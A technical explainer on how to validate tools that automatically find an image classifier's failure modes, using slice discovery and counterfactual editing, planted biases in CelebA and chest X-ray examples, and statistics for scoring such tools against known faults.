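# How to validate tools that find a classifier's failures when the true failures are unknown

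## What a diagnosis tool reports and why there is no answer key

An image classifier is a trained model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" and "dog". Developers usually judge it by its average performance on a test set, which consists of labelled images not used in training. A good average can hide a group of images on which the model does badly. Researchers have built diagnosis tools that automatically examine a trained model and report where or why it fails, without being given any labelled failure modes. A failure mode is a describable condition under which the model does systematically worse, or a feature on which it wrongly relies.

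Diagnosis tools need checking too, but the usual method of comparing a classifier's answers with the labels in the test set doesn't work for them. It would require a list of the classifier's true failures, which nobody has.

### A failure that a radiologist found by eye

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. One of the model's tasks was to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled the test images for drains and measured the model's AUC separately for collapsed lungs with and without one. AUC is the probability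 that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). It was 0.87 for collapsed lungs overall, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had drains, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The model did worst on untreated patients, who most needed it to work because an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

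A gap in AUC does not prove that a model relies on the drain, since treated and untreated lungs may differ in other ways. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *RadEdit*. They used a generative model, a network that produces images, to erase the collapsed lung from an X-ray while keeping the drain, and the classifier still reported a collapsed lung. They had to mark the drain as a region the edit could not change, because drains and collapsed lungs occur together so often in hospital data that a generative model may remove both when asked to remove one.

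The literature has a vocabulary for such cases. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, define a slice as a group of examples that share an attribute, so "collapsed lungs without chest drains" is a slice of the X-ray collection. An error slice is one on which the model does markedly worse. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) gives the condition as a formula:

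$$e(S_{y,\text{attr}}) \gg e(S_{y,\neg\text{attr}})$$

Here $e$ is the error rate, $S_{y,\text{attr}}$ is the set of images of class $y$ that have the attribute, and $S_{y,\neg\text{attr}}$ is the set of images of the same class that lack it. The formula does not specify how large the difference must be. Eyuboglu and colleagues required a gap of ten percentage points in accuracy in their experiments.

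An expert had to spot the chest-drain slice, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not think anyone could rely on that, because an auditor may fail to recognise a pattern, especially a rare one. Labelling every relevant subgroup in advance would be slow or impossible, and would still miss any subgroup the labeller had not thought of. So they also tried a simple automatic search. They clustered the images by the numbers the network computes for each one just before its final output, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same procedure barely separated images by metal hardware, which appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one.

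### Slice discovery: grouping the mistakes

That experiment is a basic form of slice discovery, which finds error slices by grouping examples, usually by clustering their embeddings together with the model's errors. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network uses to represent an input, with similar inputs placed close together. Clustering the embeddings therefore groups images that the network represents similarly.

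Many tools take their embeddings from CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in one space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with a piece of text. One network embeds the image and another embeds the text. In each batch of $N$ pairs, training pulls together the embeddings of the $N$ true pairs and pushes apart those of the $N^2-N$ mismatched ones. A photograph of a zebra ends up near the words "a photo of a zebra". CLIP can then classify images without special training for the task, by embedding the class names and picking the one nearest to the image. A diagnosis tool can also use this space to describe a group of images in words, because a direction in it can correspond to a phrase.

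Domino, the tool that Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced, works in three steps: embed, slice and describe. It starts by embedding the images with CLIP, or with a similar model for medical images. It then fits a mixture model, a type of clustering in which each cluster is a cloud of points with a centre and a spread. Ordinary clustering would use the embeddings alone. Domino also uses the true label of each image and the classifier's prediction, and it chooses the clusters that maximise

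$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{\bar{k}} P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ its true label, $\hat{y}_i$ the classifier's prediction, and $S_j$ membership of cluster $j$. The exponent $\gamma$ sets the balance. At zero, the labels and predictions drop out and the clusters reflect appearance only. As it rises, the clusters fill up with images on which the classifier made the same kind of mistake, for instance collapsed lungs that it called healthy, even if the images have less in common otherwise.

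To describe a cluster, Domino takes the average embedding of its images and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. If that class is collapsed lungs, the subtraction removes what the cluster shares with other X-rays of collapsed lungs and leaves what sets it apart from them. Domino then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest match. The whole procedure uses only the classifier's predictions, not its internal workings.

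Later tools follow the same outline but change some of the steps. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) also subtracts the class average and clusters what is left. It then pastes several images from each cluster into a collage and asks a generative vision-language model, which takes images as input and writes text, to describe the collage in five words. Other tools cluster the classifier's own embeddings instead of CLIP's. One of these is PlaneSpot, introduced in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022). It first compresses the embeddings to two dimensions because clustering is generally easier in fewer dimensions. Some tools only produce the clusters, and a person has to name them.

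### Counterfactual diagnosis: editing an image until the prediction flips

The other main kind of tool makes new images instead of sorting existing ones. It produces counterfactual edits, which are changes to an image that flip the model's output while the true class is meant to stay the same. Suppose a classifier labels a face "female", then labels it "male" after an edit adds a smile. The person's apparent gender has not changed, so the edit shows that the classifier relies on smiling.

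Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis*, automated the search for such edits in a tool called UMO. It relies on a generative model $G$ that turns a list of numbers $s$ into an image $x = G(s)$. Adding a second list $\Delta s$ gives an edited image $\hat{x} = G(s+\Delta s)$, and a suitable $\Delta s$ changes something recognisable, such as expression or hair. UMO begins with a random $\Delta s$ and adjusts it, over many generated images, to minimise a loss with four terms:

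$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta s) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + 100\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSIM}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

| Term | Formula for a two-class classifier $f$ | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $L_{\text{CE}}(f(\hat{x}),\,1-f(x))$ | A prediction that has not moved to the opposite class |
| CLIP | $L_{\text{CE}}(C(x),\,C(\hat{x}))$ | A change in the class that CLIP assigns to the image |
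| SSIM | $L_{\text{SSIM}}(x,\hat{x})$ | A change in the image's overall structure |
| Regularisation | $\lVert\Delta s\rVert_1$ | A large edit |

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $C$ is CLIP used as a classifier. Wang and colleagues chose the weights 1, 10 and 100 by trial and error.

The target and CLIP terms oppose each other. The easiest way to change a gender classifier's answer is to change the person's gender, which reveals no fault. When Wang and colleagues removed the CLIP term, the edit changed the person's gender, and when they removed the target term, the image hardly changed. Because no person labels the edited images, the class that stays fixed is only the one CLIP assigns.

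UMO applies the same $\Delta s$ to many images, so it captures a general weakness of the classifier rather than a quirk of one image. Because a classifier may have several weaknesses, UMO learns several edits at once. For each new image, it updates only the edit that already works best, so the edits become different kinds of change. UMO also repeats the search with two generative models of different designs, so that the result does not depend on the quirks of one model.

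The second stage puts the edits into words. UMO embeds each original image and its edited version with CLIP's image network $\mathcal{E}_I$ and takes the difference, $\Delta h = \mathcal{E}_I(\hat{x}) - \mathcal{E}_I(x)$. It does the same with text for every attribute $a_i$ on a candidate list, the set of attributes from which the tool may choose when it names a failure. For "smiling", the text difference $\Delta t_i$ is the embedding of "an image of a face, smiling" minus the embedding of "an image of a face". The similarity score is the average match between the two differences:

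$$S_{\text{sim}}(a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{G}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\langle \Delta h,\ \Delta t_i\rangle$$

The averages are over the generative models and the images from each. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point in the same direction.

Ranking by this score alone tends to list similar attributes. For a pair of images that differed mainly in lipstick, the top five attributes were lipstick, full lips, lip gloss, wide lips and bleeding lips. UMO therefore multiplies the score by a uniqueness factor, which shrinks for any attribute close in meaning to one already chosen. With this factor, lipstick stayed first and "bleeding lips" dropped out of the top five.

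Wang and colleagues generated the candidate list by asking the language model GPT-4 for an exhaustive set of attributes relevant to the task. For faces, the list included hairstyles, nose shapes, glasses, photo lighting and backgrounds. Users can also supply their own list or use the vocabulary of a large body of English text. With any of these lists, UMO always reports the best match, even if the true attribute is missing. Domino does the same with its candidate phrases.

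UMO grew out of an earlier tool, ZOOM, which Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*. In ZOOM the user supplies the attributes before the search starts. CLIP helps turn each one into a direction of editing, and the full edit is a weighted sum of those directions:

$$s_{\text{edit}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\frac{(\Delta s)_i}{\lVert(\Delta s)_i\rVert}$$

ZOOM adjusts only the weights $w_i$. Its loss has three terms, which encourage edits that flip the classifier's prediction, preserve the structure of the image and keep CLIP's prediction of the class the same. ZOOM then edits one attribute at a time and reports a sensitivity score for each, which is the average amount by which the classifier's output changes.

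ZOOM will not report chest drains to a user who does not think of them. UMO searches for edits without that limit, but it names them from a candidate list, which brings part of the limit back. ZOOM's score measures how strongly the classifier responds to an attribute, whereas UMO's measures how closely a successful edit resembles a phrase. An attribute can therefore rank high in UMO because it was a conspicuous part of the edit, even though a less conspicuous part flipped the prediction.

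### Why nobody can write the list of true failures

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that "no definitive ground truth exists" for the kind of diagnosis UMO performs, so they rely on classifiers in which they planted biases and on comparisons between methods. Plumb and colleagues consider it unrealistic to list all of a classifier's true failures on real data. They define a true failure, which they call a blindspot, as a set of images that share a human-understandable concept and on which the classifier does much worse than on the rest. Listing every blindspot would therefore require checking the classifier on every set of images that share such a concept.

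CelebA, a dataset of over 200,000 face photographs that many of these studies use, has labels for 40 attributes. A description can require each attribute to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, which gives $3^{40}$ combinations, about 12 billion billion. Most of them match no photograph. Only 3,120 descriptions combine two attributes and 79,040 combine three, and a computer could easily check those.

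The main obstacle, though, is that the count covers only what someone has labelled. The X-ray collection had labels for 14 conditions but none for chest drains until a radiologist added them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a study of medical imaging, notes that the failures that matter in the clinic do not always correspond to the information developers have. There is no complete list of concepts to check, and new ones appear whenever a hospital buys a different scanner or adopts a new treatment. Whether a slice counts as a failure also depends on the threshold, so a gap of eight points is a failure under one definition and not under another.

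Two ordinary measures of quality become unavailable as a result. The discovery rate is the share of true failures that a tool finds, and it needs the number of true failures as its denominator. The false discovery rate is the share of a tool's reports that match no true failure, and Plumb and colleagues note that nobody can calculate it without the complete set. (They get around this with artificial images, for which they know every failure because they created it.)

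Suppose a tool reports ten slices for a real classifier, and three of them match failures that people already knew about. Each of the other seven may be a false alarm or a discovery, so the false discovery rate could be anything from 0 to 70%. Nobody knows how many true failures the classifier has. If it has fifty, the tool has found between 6% and 20% of them, assuming no two reports concern the same failure. New images could settle whether each of the seven reports is correct, but they would not reveal how many failures the tool missed.

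### Three claims behind every report

When a tool reports that a classifier fails on "zebras with people", a user will probably conclude that the classifier does fail on those images, that "zebras with people" accurately describes the failure, and, if the report lists a few such groups, that the list is nearly complete. A validation has to support each of these conclusions separately, because each can be false while the others are true.

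Plumb and colleagues use the zebra case to show how the first claim can go wrong. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A slice discovery tool searches for errors, so it may return exactly the other 10%. The user sees only misclassified images of zebras with people and concludes that the classifier has 0% accuracy on them. With 200 such images in the data, the report would contain 20 failures and leave out 180 successes. If the classifier is also right about 90% of the time on everything else, there is no failure mode here, because its error rate on zebras with people is about the same as on other images. A high error rate inside a reported slice is therefore very weak evidence of a failure mode, since the tool selected the images for their errors.

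Even a real failure can get the wrong name. The classifier may do badly on all zebras, with or without people, in which case the report is too narrow and a developer who collects more pictures of zebras with people will fix only part of the problem. Or the name may fit the images and have nothing to do with the cause. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, press this objection against tools such as Domino. A separate model writes the description, they argue, and that model has no connection to the reasoning of the classifier under study, so the explanation may be inaccurate or may carry over the separate model's own biases. Their alternative works on classifiers that first predict a set of named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then derive the class from those. One can change a concept inside such a classifier and watch the prediction respond. I think this is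 a good answer to the objection where it applies, but

 it requires a classifier of that special design, trained with labels for the concepts, and is no help with an ordinary one.

Completeness is the hardest claim to support, and each kind of tool can miss failures for its own reasons. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches a network to ignore variation irrelevant to the class, so clustering the network's own embeddings may miss failures caused by that variation. CLIP was trained on image–text pairs from the web, and Eyuboglu and colleagues ask whether this makes some underrepresented groups less likely to show up as error slices. UMO can expose only weaknesses that its two generative models can depict, and Wang and colleagues concede that one of them had too limited a range of edits. A short report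 can therefore mean that the classifier has few faults or that the tool could not detect them. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give practitioners "a false sense of security", and they advise also running standard evaluations on accurately labelled, representative test sets.

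## Planting a known fault and checking that the model learned it

A developer who can't list a classifier's true failures can still train a classifier that has one known failure. The developer arranges the training data to produce that failure, runs the diagnosis tool on the trained classifier, and checks whether the tool reports it. A failure mode created this way is a planted fault. A planted bias is a planted fault that makes the classifier rely on an irrelevant attribute.

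Arranging the training data to plant a fault does not guarantee that the classifier learns that fault, or that it learns no others. If it did not learn the planted fault, a tool that doesn't report the fault is correct, but a tester who assumes the fault is present will count this as a miss.

### Three biased face classifiers

Wang and colleagues used this method to test UMO, their counterfactual tool, on three classifiers trained on CelebA faces. The first judged gender, and they biased it on smiling. The second detected eyeglasses and had a bias on lipstick, and the third judged age and had a bias on bangs (a fringe). They planted each bias by choosing which photographs to train on. For the gender classifier, they chose these:

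| | Smiling | Not smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 10,000 | 100 |
| Women | 100 | 10,000 |

The correlation between two yes-or-no properties is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always go together. Here it is

$$\phi = \frac{10{,}000^2 - 100^2}{10{,}100^2} \approx 0.98$$

The numerator is the product of the two large groups minus the product of the two small ones. The denominator is the square root of the product of the row and column totals, each 10,100. A classifier that used only the presence of a smile would be right on 20,000 of the 20,200 photographs, or 99%, so it would gain little accuracy by learning anything else about gender.

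For each classifier, UMO analysed 1,000 pairs of original and edited images and ranked the attributes on its candidate list. "Smiling" ranked first for the gender classifier and "lipstick" for the eyeglasses classifier, both by a wide margin. For the age classifier, "bangs" ranked second, behind "brown hair".

Wang and colleagues concluded from the third result that UMO had uncovered an existing bias as well as the planted one, so they did not count it as a miss. They found that 85.82% of the brown-haired faces in CelebA are labelled "young" and called this a strong spurious correlation.

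### Whether brown hair is a real fault

The 85.82% figure needs to be compared with the share of all CelebA faces labelled young, which is 77.4% (156,734 of 202,598) according to Dataset Ninja, a website that publishes statistics on image datasets. Brown-haired faces are about eight and a half points more likely to be labelled young than CelebA faces overall, and the correlation between brown hair and the label is weak, at about 0.10. Black hair would fit the explanation slightly better. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations, reports that 86.42% of black-haired faces are labelled young. GPT-4's list of hair colours included black, but UMO ranked black hair below both brown hair and bangs.

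A bigger problem is that the age classifier was not trained on CelebA in its ordinary proportions. Wang and colleagues say they repeated the procedure they used for gender, so the training set presumably held about 10,000 young faces with bangs, 10,000 older faces without bangs, and 100 exceptions of each kind, which would make only half of the faces young.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how strongly brown hair correlates with youth in the training set. In CelebA as a whole, about 22.8% of young faces and 12.9% of older ones have brown hair. If, within each age group, people with bangs are as likely as anyone else to have brown hair, the same percentages apply to the training set. About 64% of the brown-haired faces there would then be young, and the correlation between brown hair and youth would be about 0.13, compared with 0.98 between bangs and youth.

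The real link may have been stronger, because people with bangs differ from other people in other ways too. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) reports that women make up 77% of the faces with bangs and 69% of those with brown hair in a face dataset that uses CelebA's attribute names. Selecting young people with bangs therefore brings in more women, and probably more people with brown hair. Wang and colleagues do not report the hair colours in their training set, though they could have counted them using CelebA's labels.

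UMO's output has at least three possible explanations. The classifier may treat brown hair as a sign of youth, as Wang and colleagues believe. It may be responding to grey hair, which is real evidence of age. An edit that makes an older face look younger could turn grey hair brown, and "brown hair" would then be the closest phrase on the list, even though the classifier was responding to the loss of grey. Or the edit may have changed the hair colour along with the bangs, and CLIP may have recognised the colour more easily.

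Measuring the classifier's accuracy by hair colour would help separate these explanations. Among older people without bangs, a tester could compare those with brown hair to those with black hair, which keeps grey hair out of the comparison. If the classifier treats brown hair as a sign of youth, it will label a larger share of the brown-haired group as young. There are enough photographs for this, since *SwordBench* counts 3,587 brown-haired faces in CelebA's test split, and roughly 500 of those should be older people.

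The other useful test is to run UMO on a control model, a classifier trained in the same way but without the planted bias. For age, the control's training set has the same number of young and older faces, with bangs equally common in both groups. If UMO still puts brown hair first for the control, the planted bias did not cause that result.

Wang and colleagues came close to running this control. In an appendix, they trained an age classifier on all of CelebA, and UMO again listed brown hair among its top ten attributes. This suggests that the answer has little to do with bangs, but it does not show that the classifier relies on brown hair, because they again supported the list by counting how often each attribute occurs with each class. For a gender classifier, their evidence was even weaker. UMO reported straight hair, narrow eyes and black hair, all of which are split evenly between men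 and women in CelebA. Wang and colleagues counted them as imbalanced because most men do not have them. But only 24% of CelebA faces have black hair, so most women do not have it either. Almost any attribute would pass this test, and an explanation found after a miss needs a stricter one.

### Five ways to plant a fault

Selecting photographs to create a correlation is one of several ways to plant a fault. Eyuboglu and colleagues built a benchmark for Domino and similar tools from three kinds of fault they had seen repeatedly in published studies, and included simulated classifiers as an alternative to trained ones. Plumb and colleagues used a more forceful method in SpotCheck, their framework for testing slice discovery tools on artificial images.

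| Recipe | What the tester does | Strength in published tests | A natural fault of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare subclass | Keeps few training examples of one subclass | 1–10% of the class | Hip-fracture detectors that do badly on an uncommon type of fracture |
| Correlation | Selects images so that an attribute accompanies the class | 0.2–0.8 in Domino's benchmark, 0.98 for UMO | Melanoma detectors that rely on dermatologists' ink marks |
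| Noisy labels | Flips some labels within a subgroup | 1–30% of the subgroup | A heart-valve classifier trained on labels from imperfect automatic rules |
| Full mislabelling | Gives every image in a subgroup the wrong label | 100% of the subgroup | Unlikely to occur, as Plumb and colleagues acknowledge |
| Simulated predictions | Trains no classifier and draws its answers at random, with more errors in the slice | 40% correct inside the slice, 75–80% outside | None |

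The rare-subclass recipe resembles the way many real faults arise, but the tester controls only how common the subclass is in the training data, and the classifier may still classify it accurately. Domino's benchmark contains 55 simulated settings with rare subclasses in chest X-rays and only 15 with trained classifiers, presumably because many of the trained ones did not show the ten-point drop in accuracy that Eyuboglu and colleagues required. Plumb and colleagues removed the target groups from the training data altogether in 50 configurations, and in none of them did the classifier learn the intended faults. Their images consisted of simple shapes, and a network trained on many squares can probably recognise an unfamiliar kind of square. If the subclass is just as rare in the images that the tool examines, the tool may also miss it for lack of examples.

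With the correlation recipe, the tester sets the strength of the link exactly. Let $n$ be the size of the training set, $n_y$ the number of images in the class, $n_c$ the number with the attribute, and $\alpha$ the correlation wanted. The number of images that need to have both is

$$n_{11} = \alpha\,(n-1)\,s_y s_c + \frac{n_y n_c}{n}, \qquad s_y = \sqrt{\tfrac{n_y}{n}\left(1-\tfrac{n_y}{n}\right)}$$

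with $s_c$ defined in the same way. The other three groups follow by subtraction. (The appendix to *DOMINO* leaves out the square root. In a balanced dataset, a tester who copied the formula as printed would plant a correlation of 0.2 when aiming for 0.8.) The planted error slice consists of the images that break the pattern, such as smiling women and unsmiling men in UMO's gender test. The drawback is that choosing images by one attribute also changes how often others appear, as bangs probably did with brown hair.

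The recipe also depends on accurate attribute labels. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) compared CelebA's labels with new annotations for 12 attributes. About 17% of the faces labelled grey-haired had the wrong label, as did 21% of those labelled as having a closed mouth. For gender, the error rates were below 5%. Even a low error rate matters when there are few planted exceptions. If 2% of CelebA's smiling labels were wrong, about 200 of the 10,000 "smiling" men in UMO's gender test would not be smiling. That is twice as many as Wang and colleagues included on purpose, and it would lower the true correlation to about 0.94.

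Noisy labels let the tester choose the group and the share of wrong labels in it, but a network can learn to ignore them if they are a minority. If 30% of the labels in a group are wrong, the other 70% still favour the right answer. Plumb and colleagues found that flipping labels at this rate planted all the intended faults in only 5 of 50 configurations. At 50%, where the labels in the group carry no information, it did so in 36.

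SpotCheck images are artificial. Each has a background and may contain squares, rectangles, circles and text, which vary in size, colour and texture. The classifier has to detect whether a square is present. Plumb and colleagues pick one to three groups, such as images with both striped blue squares and text on a speckled background, and give every training image in them the wrong label. The test images keep the right labels. They chose full mislabelling because it worked every time on these images, so the tester knows exactly where the classifier fails. However, this kind of failure is odd because the classifier has to recognise the group in order to answer wrongly, and that may make the group easier for a tool to find.

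A tester who plants several faults at once must also ensure that only one description of them is correct. Suppose the classifier fails on all striped squares and on plain orange squares. These are all the squares that are striped or orange, so they can also be described as all orange squares and the striped squares that are not orange. A tool that reports the second pair describes the failures correctly but would score zero under SpotCheck. Plumb and colleagues avoid this by making any two planted groups differ in at least two features.

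Simulated predictions remove the need for a classifier. For each image, Eyuboglu and colleagues draw a predicted probability from one of four distributions, depending on the image's true class and whether it belongs to the planted slice. They do this because a trained classifier may also fail on other meaningful groups, and a tool that found one of those instead of the planted slice would appear to have failed. In a simulation, the remaining errors are random. But random errors have no cause in the image, so the method can only test whether a tool groups errors correctly. It can't test PlaneSpot, which clusters the classifier's own embeddings, or UMO, which needs a classifier that responds to its edits.

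### Checking the planted classifier

Before running the tool, the tester should check the classifier, starting with whether it fails on the planted group. This means comparing its performance on correctly labelled test images from inside and outside the group. Eyuboglu and colleagues made this comparison for the trained classifiers in their benchmark, but Wang and colleagues don't report one for their three biased classifiers. Their gender classifier probably learned to rely on smiling, because the correlation between the two was 0.98. It is less certain that their eyeglasses classifier learned its planted bias, because glasses are easy to see and a network may learn to detect them directly.

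Plumb and colleagues point out that a drop in accuracy on the planted group may come entirely from a smaller group inside it. If a classifier does badly on zebras standing near people but well on all other zebras, its accuracy on zebras as a whole still falls, and the tester may wrongly record "zebras" as the known fault. Splitting the planted group by every other available label will catch some of these cases.

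The tester also has to look for failures outside the planted group. This is easy with SpotCheck, because the tester knows every feature of every image. Plumb and colleagues measured close to 0% accuracy inside the planted groups and about 99% outside them, so another fault could explain errors on only about 1% of the images outside the groups. With photographs, the tester can check only the attributes someone has labelled.

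UMO's eyeglasses test shows why this matters even when the tool gives the expected answer. CelebA has only 13,193 faces with glasses. If the figures in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* hold for CelebA, about 21% of these faces (about 2,800) are women's, while 99% of the faces with lipstick are women's. CelebA therefore does not have 10,000 faces with both glasses and lipstick. If Wang and colleagues kept the group sizes of their gender test, they must have paired glasses with the absence of lipstick. At least 79% of the glasses class would then be men, and about 99% of the no-glasses class would be women. A classifier trained on these faces could rely on lipstick, beards, long hair or anything else that differs between men and women. *Beyond Identity* (2020), a study of what face-recognition systems store about a person, found that earrings and makeup also appear mostly on female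 faces in CelebA.

"Lipstick" may thus be a correct answer, or one visible part of a gender bias. A tester could check by comparing the classifier's predictions for women with and without lipstick, none of them wearing glasses. If the classifier relies on lipstick itself, it will wrongly predict glasses more often for the women without it.

A tester can prevent some of these unintended faults by balancing the other attributes too, for instance by using only women in the eyeglasses test, but this works only for labelled attributes. In CelebA, 46% of blond people have wavy hair, compared with 29% of everyone else, according to counts in *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024), and a tester could balance that. The same paper notes that blond hair tends to be longer, but CelebA has no label for length, so the researchers had to judge this by eye. *Attention IoU* (2025) lists hair length and the visible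 area of hair among the unlabelled biases that earlier studies had found in the dataset.

The tester next trains a control model. For UMO's gender test, the training set would contain 5,050 faces from each of the four groups, so that smiling does not predict gender. The tester confirms that the control performs about equally well on smiling and unsmiling faces, then runs the tool on it. If the tool still reports smiling, its success on the biased classifier is weak evidence that it can find faults. This could happen if smiles are easy for the generative model to edit and for CLIP to recognise. A classifier trained on the ordinary CelebA data is not a good control, because women account for 65% of smiling faces but only 58% of all faces, so it may learn a weak link between smiling and gender.

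The last check is to vary the strength of the planted fault. Wang and colleagues tested one strength, at which nearly every image fits the pattern. The table shows what other correlations would look like in a balanced training set of the same size (20,200 images).

| Correlation | Exceptions in each class | Accuracy from the planted attribute alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the control) | 5,050 | 50% |
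| 0.2 | 4,040 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 3,030 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 2,020 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 1,010 | 90% |
| 0.98 | 100 | 99% |

Even the strongest correlation in Domino's benchmark leaves ten times as many exceptions as UMO's test. As the tester weakens the correlation, the tool will at some point stop reporting the planted attribute. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that slice discovery is particularly difficult when the planted fault is weak. But a weaker correlation also makes the classifier less likely to learn the fault, so the tester should record the classifier's accuracy gap at each strength alongside the tool's output. If the gap disappears at 0.4 and the tool stops reporting the attribute at the same strength, the tool has not failed. If the classifier still does 15 points worse on the exceptions and the tool reports nothing, the tester has found a limit of the tool.

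### When the planting fails

Some classifiers will fail the first check, and leaving them out can distort the results. Plumb and colleagues had this problem when they repeated their tests on COCO, a large collection of photographs with labelled objects. They trained classifiers to detect animals, vehicles or furniture and, as with the artificial shapes, mislabelled every training image in the chosen groups. About half of the groups were broad, such as "zebras", while the rest were narrow and involved a second object, such as "elephants with people".

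Plumb and colleagues counted a fault as learned if the classifier's recall, the share of relevant images that it detects, was at least 20 percentage points lower inside the affected group of images than outside it. In 65 of 90 configurations, the classifier learned all the intended faults. They dropped the other 25.

| Faults planted in each classifier | Configurations that learned all of them | Narrow faults as a share of those learned |
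|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 of 30 | 54% |
| 2 | 20 of 30 | 47% |
| 3 | 19 of 30 | 40% |

We should expect some decline in the middle column, because failing to learn a single fault rules out the whole configuration. If a classifier had an independent 87% chance of learning each fault, it would learn all three about 65% of the time, which is close to what happened. The last column is more troublesome. When Plumb and colleagues planted more faults, the classifiers were less likely to learn the narrow ones, so the remaining configurations contained more broad faults. This favours tools good at finding broad faults. It also confounds any comparison between classifiers with one fault and classifiers with three, because the number of faults and their breadth change together. Since narrow faults were generally harder for the tools to detect, such a comparison would understate the problem that extra faults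 cause.

Plumb and colleagues ran two more sets of experiments to separate the effect of the number of faults from the effect of their breadth. In one, they varied the number of faults and used only broad ones. In the other, they planted a single fault and varied its breadth. These experiments still leave out the faults that the classifier failed to learn. Plumb and colleagues drew the broad faults from 22 object categories that they already knew a classifier would learn, so the results apply to faults that are easy to plant. A tester should at least report how many plantings failed and of what kind, so that readers can see which faults the test left out.

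### How many planted faults are enough

Wang and colleagues planted three biases, and UMO ranked all three first or second. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because the paper's full candidate list for faces has roughly 200 entries, and a random ranking would put a given entry in the top two about once in a hundred tries. (That list omits "bangs", which appears in a shorter table of examples in the same paper, so UMO must have used a slightly different version.) The three results show that UMO can find a strong planted bias, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it will.

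Suppose a tool has a fixed probability $p$ of finding a planted fault. It will find three out of three with probability $p^3$. The usual one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

$$p^3 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.37$$

A tool that finds only 37% of such faults would still find three out of three one time in twenty, so this result doesn't rule out a discovery rate that low. The bound also depends on what the tester counts as a success. If only first place counts, UMO succeeded in two of three tries and the bound falls to about 14%. The tester should therefore decide what counts as a success before running the tool.

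For $n$ successes in a row, the bound is $0.05^{1/n}$. A tester who wants to claim a discovery rate of at least 80% needs 14 successes without a miss. A claim of at least 90% needs 29, because $0.9^{28}$ is just above 0.05 and $0.9^{29}$ is below it. A single miss raises the requirement for 90% to 46 faults, of which the tool must find 45. Testing this many faults is feasible, since Wang and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics card, and Eyuboglu and colleagues trained classifiers for 520 correlation settings on natural images alone.

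The calculation assumes that the planted faults are independent, random examples of the faults the claim covers. Training 29 classifiers with the same smiling bias from different random starting points would show that the result is repeatable, but it would still test only one fault. Wang and colleagues chose their three biases themselves, all from one face dataset and all apparently at the same very high strength, so even the 37% bound applies only to faults of that kind. To support a claim about weaker biases, or about animals or X-rays, a tester would have to list possible faults of that type, pick from the list at random, and count every fault the classifier learned, including those the tool missed.

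## Scoring a tool against planted faults

Once a tester knows which faults a classifier has learned, they can score a tool's reports against those faults. A reported slice rarely matches a planted one exactly. It may contain half of the right images and a few wrong ones, or it may mix two faults. The tester therefore needs a rule for how close a match has to be, and the choice of rule can change which tool scores best.

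The rules below apply to slice discovery tools, which report sets of images. A counterfactual tool such as UMO ranks attributes, so the tester only has to look up the rank of the planted attribute.

### Precision-at-10

The simplest score is precision-at-10, the share of a reported slice's ten highest-ranked images that belong to the known slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues let each tool search for slices in one set of images. They then computed the score on a second set, ranking its images by how well they fitted a reported slice.

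Call the known slices $T_1,\dots,T_M$ and the reported slices $R_1,\dots,R_K$. Each known slice gets the score of whichever report matches it best, and the tester averages over the known slices:

$$\text{precision-at-10} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ \max_{k}\ P_{10}(T_m, R_k)$$

Here $P_{10}(T_m,R_k)$ is the share of the top ten images in $R_k$ that belong to $T_m$. The score suits how people use these tools, since a user will probably look at the first few images of a slice and guess what they have in common.

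Scoring a tool by its best match favours tools that report many slices. Suppose the known slice makes up 10% of the images and a tool ranks images at random. On average, it will score 0.10 if it reports one slice but about 0.26 if it reports ten, because only the best of the ten random lists counts. A tester should therefore let every tool report the same maximum number of slices and publish the score of a random ranking next to the others.

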